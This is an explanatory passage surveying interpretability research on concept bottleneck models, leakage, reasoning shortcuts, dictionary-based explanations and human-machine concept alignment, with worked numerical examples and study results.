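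The accuracy gap is still small on the usual benchmarks. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.6% accuracy for a concept bottleneck model and 64.5% for an unrestricted network on the bird species, and 84.0% against 84.7% on a celebrity-face task. These datasets come with concepts chosen to suit them. If the concept list omits information the task needs, a strict bottleneck discards it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) names this as a frequent cause of lost accuracy.

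### A language model with 33,700 named concepts

No textbook lists the concepts that a general language model needs. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), developers of bottleneck models for text therefore often have another language model propose the list, or use methods that discover and refine it automatically.

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. To build its vocabulary, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) had a language model tag millions of passages, which produced nearly 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Including a few short lists for tone and similar properties, the final vocabulary had 33,732 labels. A smaller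 model then applied the labels to more than a trillion tokens of training text.

Steerling has a concept module between its main network and its output layer. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts of the model. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its contribution.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module. The module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The first comparison is better evidence of how the vocabulary affects performance, because the open models differ from Steerling in many other ways. Steerling is far smaller than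 the leading models of 2026.

An automatically made vocabulary might consist of fluent names for meaningless clusters. To check, Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts and listed the words most typical of each one's passages, using the ratio

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that makes up 0.2% of the words in a concept's passages and 0.01% of all words has a lift of 20. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these lists alone. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a follow-up with 34 of the concepts, people rated the automatic names about as highly as names that other people had written, and far above the names of neighbouring concepts.

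So most of the names describe something, but Steerling's training still uses a language model's judgment as ground truth. Another language model rated the relevance of the assigned labels to new passages at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who correct a concept in Steerling are correcting a value it learned from these labels.

### When a concept's value carries extra information

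A concept bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still pass on other information through the concept values. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so training may push the model to encode it in the concept values.

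Suppose that patients need a certain drug if the tumour is high-grade or has spread, that the four kinds of patient are equally common, and that "high grade" is the only concept:

| Tumour | Spread | Needs the drug | True value of "high grade" | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | No | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low-grade | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| High-grade | No | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| High-grade | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

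If values above 0.5 count as "high grade", the model is always right about the concept. An answer predictor that receives the true values can be right about the drug for at most 75% of patients, but one that receives the model's values can be right for all of them, because the concept's probability also encodes the answer. It can do this by recommending the drug whenever the value exceeds 0.25.

The code also makes human corrections unreliable. A doctor who sees 0.4 for a patient with a low-grade tumour may change it to the true value, 0, which changes the recommendation from right to wrong.

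Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by how much more the model's value $\hat{c}$ reveals about the answer $y$ than the true concept $c$ does:

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a value removes. In the example, the true concept removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty and the model's value removes all of them, so the score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. A companion score measures how much the model's concept values reveal about one another beyond what the true concepts do.

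Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with almost the same concept and answer accuracy, then gave each model's answer predictor the true concepts. The last column shows how far the resulting accuracy fell below that of an answer predictor trained on true concepts.

| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
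|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | A | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | B | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Simple 2D shapes | A | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | B | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Simple 3D shapes | A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On the 3D shapes, models A and B were trained identically except that concept errors counted ten times as much for A. Raising this weight, $\lambda$, generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and a very high $\lambda$ made the answers worse. Leakage also came from an incomplete concept list, an answer predictor too simple for the true relationship between concepts and answer, and concept values that can express more than the labels do. Koh and colleagues had already seen a symptom of leakage in 2020, when giving the true concepts to an X-ray model trained with a low $\lambda$ slightly increased its error.

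The most direct remedy is to train the two parts independently and pass on only 0 or 1. In the example, 0.4 becomes 0, which removes the code but also lowers the accuracy to 75%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding an ad hoc way of limiting the information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for tolerating some leakage and notes that confining the answer predictor to the bottleneck can make it much less accurate. Leakage may be acceptable in a model whose users only want its answers, but the doctor in the example needs to know what will happen when she changes a value.

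Some recent concept bottleneck models still leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts and tests whether accuracy falls to chance, as it should if the model relies on the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A popular kind of bottleneck model that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly, because its answer predictor inferred the class from continuous concept values.

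### Side channels

Developers who don't want to lose accuracy can let some information bypass the named concepts openly. The answer predictor then receives extra values $u$, which come from the input and have no names:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, u)$$

Koh and colleagues noted that $u$ may also contain information about the named concepts. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0 while $u$ still contains information about the spur, the grade may hardly change, and she might wrongly conclude that bone spurs have little effect on the model's grade.

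The answers of a model with a side channel can depend only loosely on its concepts, so high answer accuracy is no evidence that the model uses its vocabulary well. On the face task, Colamonaco and colleagues found that such a model predicted concepts less accurately than the plain bottleneck model (76.8% against 81.3%) but got slightly more answers right (84.8% against 84.0%).

The 2026 survey describes a countermeasure that trains the side channel so that an opposing network cannot recover the named concepts from it. Earlier work that Madsen and colleagues build on pushes the unnamed part to be perpendicular to the named concepts. This is a weaker safeguard, because perpendicular directions can carry the same information. For example, the activations $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$ are perpendicular, and each reveals $c$ completely.

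Steerling's exact sum lets users measure how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that this share grew as they trained larger models. Users still have to check the share for each prediction, because the named concepts explain only that part of it.

### Looking at what a concept has come to mean

Even without leakage or a side channel, a value called "striped" may respond to something other than stripes. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) count a model as interpretable only if its concepts mean the same as the user's, so that "red" picks out the same objects for both. High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the model may rely on a shortcut.

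The prototype-grounded concept models of Colamonaco and colleagues let a person look at the evidence for each concept. A prototype is a small picture that the model compares with parts of its input. The model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation program cuts the photograph into parts, such as the hair and the face.
2. The model compares each part with its learned prototypes and selects the most similar one.
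3. The part takes over the concepts listed for that prototype, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. The answer predictor computes the answer from these concepts, each passed on as 0 or 1.

The meaning of a concept is then the set of prototypes that have it. If two prototypes $p_1$ and $p_2$ are listed as red, then

$$\text{red} \iff (\text{looks like } p_1) \text{ or } (\text{looks like } p_2)$$

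A person can check whether each picture in the table of prototypes shows the concepts beside it. To keep the pictures informative, the model replaces each prototype halfway through training with the closest part of a real training image. It also recomputes the numbers it uses for each prototype from that prototype's picture, so they can't contain information that isn't in the picture.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested whether people could use the table to repair the model. They trained it on pairs of coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, and it learned some bad prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 listed as a 5. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

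Compared with the plain bottleneck model, prototypes reduced concept accuracy to 78.5% and answer accuracy to 83.0% on the faces, but left both about the same on the birds. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate, but the table takes longer to check. The table also doesn't show what makes a picture similar to a prototype. A neural network computes the similarity, and it may match a new picture to a striped prototype because of colour rather than stripes. Anyone checking the table should therefore also look at which new pictures the model assigns to each prototype.

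### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some developers supply only the answers and the rule that connects concepts to answers. They hope that only the intended meanings will make the rule give the right answers, so that the model learns those. If other meanings satisfy the rule equally well, the model may learn them instead, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

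The simplest case uses pictures of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model has to read both digits and then apply this rule, which is fixed and correct. Suppose that it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits in the pictures | Right answer | Digits the model reads | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
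| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

By inverting the digits, the model can get every answer right while getting every concept wrong. More pictures of the same kind can't help, because the inverted reading gives the right answers for them too. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained such a model 20 times. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 inverted the digits.

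Interchange interventions wouldn't reveal the inversion either. If researchers copy the first digit's value from one run into another, the answer changes exactly as the rule requires, because both values remain inverted. But a person who corrects only one digit would notice that the correction makes a right answer wrong. For example, given pictures of 0 and 1, the model reads 1 and 0 and correctly answers 1. Changing the first reading to its true value gives 0 and 0, which leads to a wrong answer.

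Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give a more dangerous example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Since both lead to the same action, the car can learn a "red light" concept that also responds to pedestrians and still stop whenever it should. Later, someone adds a rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. In an emergency, the car now classifies a pedestrian as a red light and drives on. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) adds that shortcuts also undermine formal verification. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active doesn't guarantee that it stops for pedestrians, because the concept may fail to detect them.

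How much an answer reveals about the concepts depends on the rule. Three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) have eight possible combinations. Only one lets the car go, so "go" determines all three concepts, while "stop" is compatible with the other seven combinations.

Labels for the concepts themselves rule out the wrong meanings, and van Krieken and colleagues call them the most reliable remedy, though a costly one. In the exclusive-or case, a few pictures labelled "0" would in principle be enough if the model uses the same network to read each digit separately, because the only alternative to the correct reading is then to swap 0 and 1.

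A second task that uses the same concepts can also settle their meaning. Suppose the model must also give the sum of the two digits. Two pictures of 0 should give 0, but the inverted reading gives 1 + 1 = 2. Marconato and colleagues explain that the sum rules out every incorrect reading even with all ten digits, provided that the same network reads each digit separately. Two pictures of the same digit must add up to twice its value, which fixes the reading of that digit.

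That proviso about the network matters a great deal. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses the exclusive-or of three binary digits. A model that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would get the answer wrong. If the model reads each digit separately with the same network, two examples are therefore enough to fix the meaning of the digits, namely 0, 0, 0 with the answer 0 and 0, 0, 1 with the answer 1. If the network reads all three digits together, it can mistake any combination for another with the same answer and still be right about the answer. There are $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ ways to assign the combinations like this, and only one is correct.

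If no further labels or tasks are available, the model can at least represent its uncertainty about the digits. For two different digits, each either 0 or 1, it should give a probability of one half to "0, 1" and one half to "1, 0". Many models can't do this because they treat the digits as independent. If such a model gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each digit, each of the four combinations gets a probability of one quarter, which makes the answer uncertain too. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a model without this restriction, and it learned to give the right answers while still representing the uncertainty about the digits.

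Ordinary concept bottleneck models are less exposed because they have concept labels, but how much less depends on how many concepts are labeled. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested several kinds of model, including a concept bottleneck model, on the exclusive-or of four digits. All of them got most answers right, but their concept accuracy was 50%.

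### Describing the input with a dictionary

All these models need special training. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) presents DictXAI, a method that works on existing models. It explains a prediction in terms of a dictionary, a list of patterns fixed in advance that can occur in the input. For a picture, a pattern might be a short stroke at a certain place and angle.

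DictXAI begins by describing the input $x$ as a sum of a few dictionary items $d_1, \ldots, d_K$. It finds the strength $\alpha_j$ of each item by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} |\alpha_j|$$

The two terms favour an accurate sum with few active items, as in the loss of a sparse autoencoder. But DictXAI's sum describes the picture rather than the network's activations, and DictXAI solves the problem separately for each input, without a trained encoder.

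The sum never matches the input perfectly, and the network might respond differently to the approximation. DictXAI therefore adds whatever is missing as one extra item, the residual $d_0$, with a strength of 1:

$$d_0 = x - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j, \qquad f(x) = f\Big(d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j\Big)$$

The network $f$ receives exactly the original input, so its prediction stays the same.

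Finally, an attribution method divides the prediction among the items. With layer-wise relevance propagation, each pixel $i$ passes its relevance $R_i$ on to the items in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[\alpha_j d_j]_i}{x_i}\, R_i$$

Suppose that a picture has three pixels with the values (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary contains a stroke (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a dot (0, 0, 1). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best strengths are 4.5 for the stroke and 1.5 for the dot. If the pixels have relevances of 2, 4 and 4, the items receive the following:

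| Item | Contribution to the three pixels | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | (2.7, 3.6, 0) | 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.4 |
| Dot | (0, 0, 1.5) | 0.75 × 4 = 3.0 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.6 |

The relevances still add up to 10, but 1.6 of that total belongs to the residual, which has no name. Analysts can also use other attribution methods, such as subtracting one item from the input and measuring how much the prediction changes.

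### Learned, analytic and measured dictionaries

Schnake and colleagues compare dictionaries from three sources. These are the examples they built, with the mean squared error of the description where they measured it on the same 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits:

| Source of the items | Input | Items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | Handwritten digits | 800 | 0.017 |
| Formula | Handwritten digits | 10,001 | 0.032 |
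| Formula | Heart recordings | 300,000 | – |
| Laboratory measurement | Spectra of microbes | 1,104 | – |

The learned dictionary describes the digits almost twice as accurately with less than a tenth of the items, because training adapts the items to the data. However, the learned items have no names, so someone still has to look at each stroke and decide what it represents.

The items generated by a formula are striped patches in every combination of 20 angles, 20 sizes and 25 positions, plus one uniform item for overall brightness. Each has an exact description from the start, such as its angle and position. The higher error means that more of the picture ends up in the residual. This error concerns only the picture, so it doesn't mean that the explanations are less faithful.

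The heart recordings show the benefit of items that specialists recognise. Schnake and colleagues trained a network to tell whether the main spike of the heartbeat is narrow or wide. A wide spike can indicate heart disease. The network classified 95% of test recordings correctly. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the spikes without showing how the network judged their width. DictXAI used items with known widths, and its explanations suggested that the network detects wide spikes and outputs "narrow" whenever it detects none.

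They tested this by adding noise to the recordings. Moderate noise moved the predictions towards "narrow", as expected if the noise hides the wide spikes, though extreme noise reversed the effect. A noisy recording from a wearable device could therefore make a sick patient look healthy.

Laboratory measurement gives the most concrete meanings. Researchers grew 23 kinds of microbe separately and measured the spectrum of each 48 times, which gave a library of 1,104 items. DictXAI can use this library to attribute the similarity score between two mixed samples to particular microbes. Much of the similarity between raw spectra came from a broad background, but after filtering, almost all of it came from microbes present in both samples. If a microbe or contaminant is missing from the library, DictXAI leaves its contribution in the residual or wrongly attributes it to something in the library.

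### What stays unexplained inside

A dictionary of inputs avoids polysemantic neurons, and analysts can use the same one to compare different networks. It can also help remove irrelevant cues from training data. But it explains only which patterns in the input affected the prediction, not what the network computes from them.

Suppose one network adds three numbers by computing $a + b$ first, and another computes $b + c$ first. Removing an input changes both outputs by the same amount, so an explanation based on removing inputs would be identical for both networks. To find out whether a network follows a particular procedure, researchers still have to look inside it, for example with interchange interventions.

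Many concepts are also not patterns that one can add to an input. A dictionary may contain the strokes of the lettering in a copyright tag, but "copyright notice" covers different wordings, typefaces and positions. The reader of the explanation has to recognise the notice from the strokes, much as with a heatmap. Concepts such as "past tense" are even harder for DictXAI to represent, since it works only on inputs of a fixed size and can't yet handle raw text. Schnake and colleagues also warn that the number of dictionary items needed may grow exponentially with input size.

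The explanation depends on the dictionary as well as on the network. If a dictionary contains two similar strokes, the sparse description may use only one of them, so another dictionary could divide the same relevance differently. An analyst can check for this by repeating the explanation with a slightly different dictionary. The analyst should also report how much of the relevance went to the residual.

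## Handling features that match no human concept

Suppose that a network for chest X-rays has a unit that raises the pneumonia score whenever it is active, but no label fits it. The concept list has no match, and people who look at the X-rays that activate it most can't agree on what these have in common. The analyst may have chosen a bad unit, such as a direction that mixes two features. The list may lack a concept that specialists know. The unit may respond to an artefact of the data, such as the grain of one hospital's scanner. Or the network may have found a sign of pneumonia that people have missed. Different tests support each diagnosis:

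| Diagnosis | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen unit | Search for units again with other settings and seeds, and label groups of units together | The unit vanishes or splits into parts that have names |
| Gap in the concept list | Let specialists describe the activating inputs in any words they like | Their description predicts the unit's activation on new inputs |
| Artefact of the data | Measure the unit on data from other sources, and edit out suspected cues | The unit no longer goes with the disease |
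| Something unknown to people | Run all the tests above, then an experiment on patients or samples | The unit recurs, nobody can describe it, its link with the disease holds elsewhere, and the experiment finds a physical counterpart |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Sparse autoencoder features vary between training runs, so a unit that fails to reappear may still reflect something real that another run divided differently. Data from a second hospital won't expose an artefact that both hospitals share, such as when both X-ray their sickest patients in bed. Two diagnoses can also be true at once. The copyright tag on the horse photographs was both an artefact and something no annotator had thought to list.

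### How far human and machine representations overlap

The more a network's features overlap with people's, the less often an analyst should expect to find an unknown one. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on picking the odd one out of three objects. For people, the study used 4.7 million existing judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, an older image classifier called VGG-16, it took the activations just before the output and calculated their dot product for each pair of pictures. The pair with the highest dot product counted as the most similar, and the third picture was the odd one out.

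They then looked for a short list of non-negative weights for each object that would predict these choices. Suppose a person's weights for food and roundness are (3, 1) for an orange, (3, 0) for a banana and (0, 1) for a tennis ball. Multiplying each pair's matching weights and adding the products gives 9 for orange and banana, 1 for orange and ball, and 0 for banana and ball, so the ball is the odd one out. A network with the weights (1, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 3) for the same objects has totals of 1, 9 and 0, so its odd one out is the banana.

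The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Raters found that most human dimensions concerned what things are, such as food, while many of the network's concerned how things look or mixed the two. Human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55 across all pairs of objects. The best-matching individual dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily for the rest.

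Even well-matched dimensions differed in ways that a label would hide. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, but it also had high values for cages and mesh, and low values for some pictures of animals. Mahner and colleagues had checked their interpretations of the network dimensions with heatmaps, generated images and edited pictures, and all three checks seemed to confirm them. The mismatch appeared only when they compared the human and network dimensions picture by picture. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network also made the same choice for different reasons.

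Some networks differ from people more than others. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, had a visual bias, but a weaker one than VGG-16. The result also concerns judgments of similarity, and people may rely more on appearance when recognising objects.

Features that many networks share tend to be closer to human ones. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions, then split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half. The universal half predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices and the specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. People also found the universal dimensions easier to interpret. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) found that some of the more than 200,000 dimensions it examined recur across architectures and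 tasks, and that these encode meaning as well as simple image statistics.

An unnamed feature that occurs in only one network is more likely to be a quirk of that network. But a real discovery might also appear at first in only the strongest network.

Training can also remove the difference between a network's representations and human concepts. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) describes learning a transformation, $x' = Wx + b$, that maps a network's activations $x$ into a space of human similarity judgments. But an explanation in terms of $x'$ may not be faithful to a network that still computes its answers from $x$.

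### Concept frustration

A gap in a concept list can leave a trace in how the listed concepts relate to each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. These are some distances in Earth radii, measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth:

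| Position | To the North Pole | To the South Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, 60° from the North Pole | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| Surface, at the equator | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Halfway to the centre, 60° from the North Pole | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The traveller expects to get farther from one pole when getting closer to the other. A walk to the equator fits this expectation, but a descent brings both poles closer, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Both distances shrink as depth increases, so one would expect them to rise and fall together, yet on the surface one grows as the other shrinks. On a flat Earth, depth would not affect either distance, so there would be no conflict.

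In general, let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between two known concepts $r$ and $l$, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to a hidden concept $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

For the poles and depth, the left side is negative, and the right side is positive because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The strength of the frustration is the size of the product $S_{rj}S_{lj}$ for the hidden concept that conflicts most.

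To apply this to a model, Parisini and colleagues take the directions of the known concepts from a concept bottleneck model and the candidates for hidden ones from a sparse autoencoder. They compare directions in a "task-aligned" geometry, which counts only those differences in activations that affect the answer. For two directions $q$ and $d$, the comparison is

$$\langle q, d\rangle_F = q^\top F\, d, \qquad F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^\top$$

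Here $p$ is the probability that an unrestricted classifier gives to one of two answers, and $g$ is how fast the score behind that probability changes with each activation. The average covers inputs where the classifier is uncertain. Suppose there are two activations and only the first affects the answer. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary dot product of 1 − 4 = −3, so they seem opposed. In the task-aligned geometry only the first numbers count, so the result is positive.

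In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, a model had to tell whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. Frustration was higher on the round Earth than on the flat one in the task-aligned geometry (p = 0.0054), but the ordinary geometry showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). The simulations don't fully match the story, however, because one pole distance rises as the other falls only among points at the same depth. The simulations spread depths evenly from the surface to the centre, and the overall correlation between the two distances is slightly positive (about 0.14) because points near the centre are close to both poles.

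Frustration doesn't prove that a concept is missing. In the earlier superposition example, the directions for horse, lettering and snow were 120° apart, so each pair had a similarity of −0.5. They would count as frustrated in the ordinary geometry, with a strength of 0.25, although the only problem is that three concepts share two neurons.

When a hidden concept does matter, it can limit what a bottleneck model achieves. Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the best possible accuracy, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose that the answer is "yes" when $k + u$ is positive, where $k$ is known and $u$ is hidden. Let $u$ equal $\rho k$ plus an independent part that varies as much as $k$ does. A model that receives only $k$ can then be right at most this often:

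$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\,|1 + \rho|$$

This gives 81% for $\rho = 0.5$, 75% for $\rho = 0$ and 65% for $\rho = -0.5$, where the hidden concept partly cancels the known one. On 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were indeed less accurate when hidden concepts worked against the relations among known concepts than when they reinforced those relations. The accuracy of unrestricted models did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the tasks themselves had not become harder.

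The two real tasks were recognising sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the hidden concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. For the birds, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. When Parisini and colleagues added the hidden concept to the bottleneck model, its directions for the two known concepts shifted and became more consistent with the same autoencoder features (p = 0.0488 in each task). The ordinary geometry showed no such change.

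This evidence is modest because it rests on ten rounds of cross-validation per task, with overlapping training sets, and the p-values are barely below 0.05. The researchers also chose the missing concepts themselves, knowing they would produce the conflict. The experiment shows that adding the right concept changes how a model represents the others, but not that the score would lead someone to a concept they didn't already have.

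### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that it has and people lack. Their method has four steps:

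1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and find a direction along which the chosen line scores higher at every move.
3. Keep the direction only if it is teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely finds the right move in positions that exemplify the concept, must improve on new examples after training on others.
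4. Keep it only if it is novel, meaning that one can rebuild it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected line, the second step solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ favours a direction that involves few neurons. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because $v = 0$ would otherwise satisfy it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tested the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of unseen cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts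 from the chess program Stockfish.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that exemplified three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. They were never given a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

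| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares farther, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can profitably give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

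Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept because it had only four participants. It also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that anyway. The study measured how often they matched AlphaZero's moves, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they played better.

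It remains unclear what the concepts are. The researchers describe them roughly, for example as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that these descriptions may miss part of the idea. They also linked the concepts to known ones in a graph, which connected the concept behind the bishop puzzle with gaining space and recapturing pieces. So people may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can say what it is.

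### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume a familiar meaning. If researchers call a neuron that tracks positive and negative reviews the "sentiment neuron", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that its meaning is still open.

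They discuss several objections. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that machines that surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another is that existing words suffice, since one can always write a longer description. They concede that a description may be possible for any concept, but say it would be too cumbersome to use, as if one had to define "house" every time one mentioned a house. Their argument is therefore more about convenience than about the limits of understanding, and it is weaker than the claim in their title.

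Their method adds a word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its input embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \text{average of } L(x, y_c, y_r)$$

Each prompt $x$ contains the new word, and the loss $L$ is low when the model favours the response $y_c$, which shows the concept, over $y_r$, which does not. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behaviour on prompts without the word does not change.

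Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma. One new word was meant to enforce a requested length. On test questions that called for responses of several hundred words, Gemma never met the requirement without the new word and often met it with the word. A second new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, its guess was nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The second word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

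Those two words taught the model human concepts. A third instead captured a concept from the model, namely what Gemma itself rates as a good response. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for answers to requests for "extremely good" responses in this sense, and 3.2 for answers to requests for "extremely not good" ones. In the paper's example, the "not good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal, which fits Gemma's tendency to give refusals its lowest scores.

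A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and short text. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model could also describe the words, although it had not been trained on descriptions of them. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

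The researchers tested such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether they had the same effect. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single synonym for each concept.

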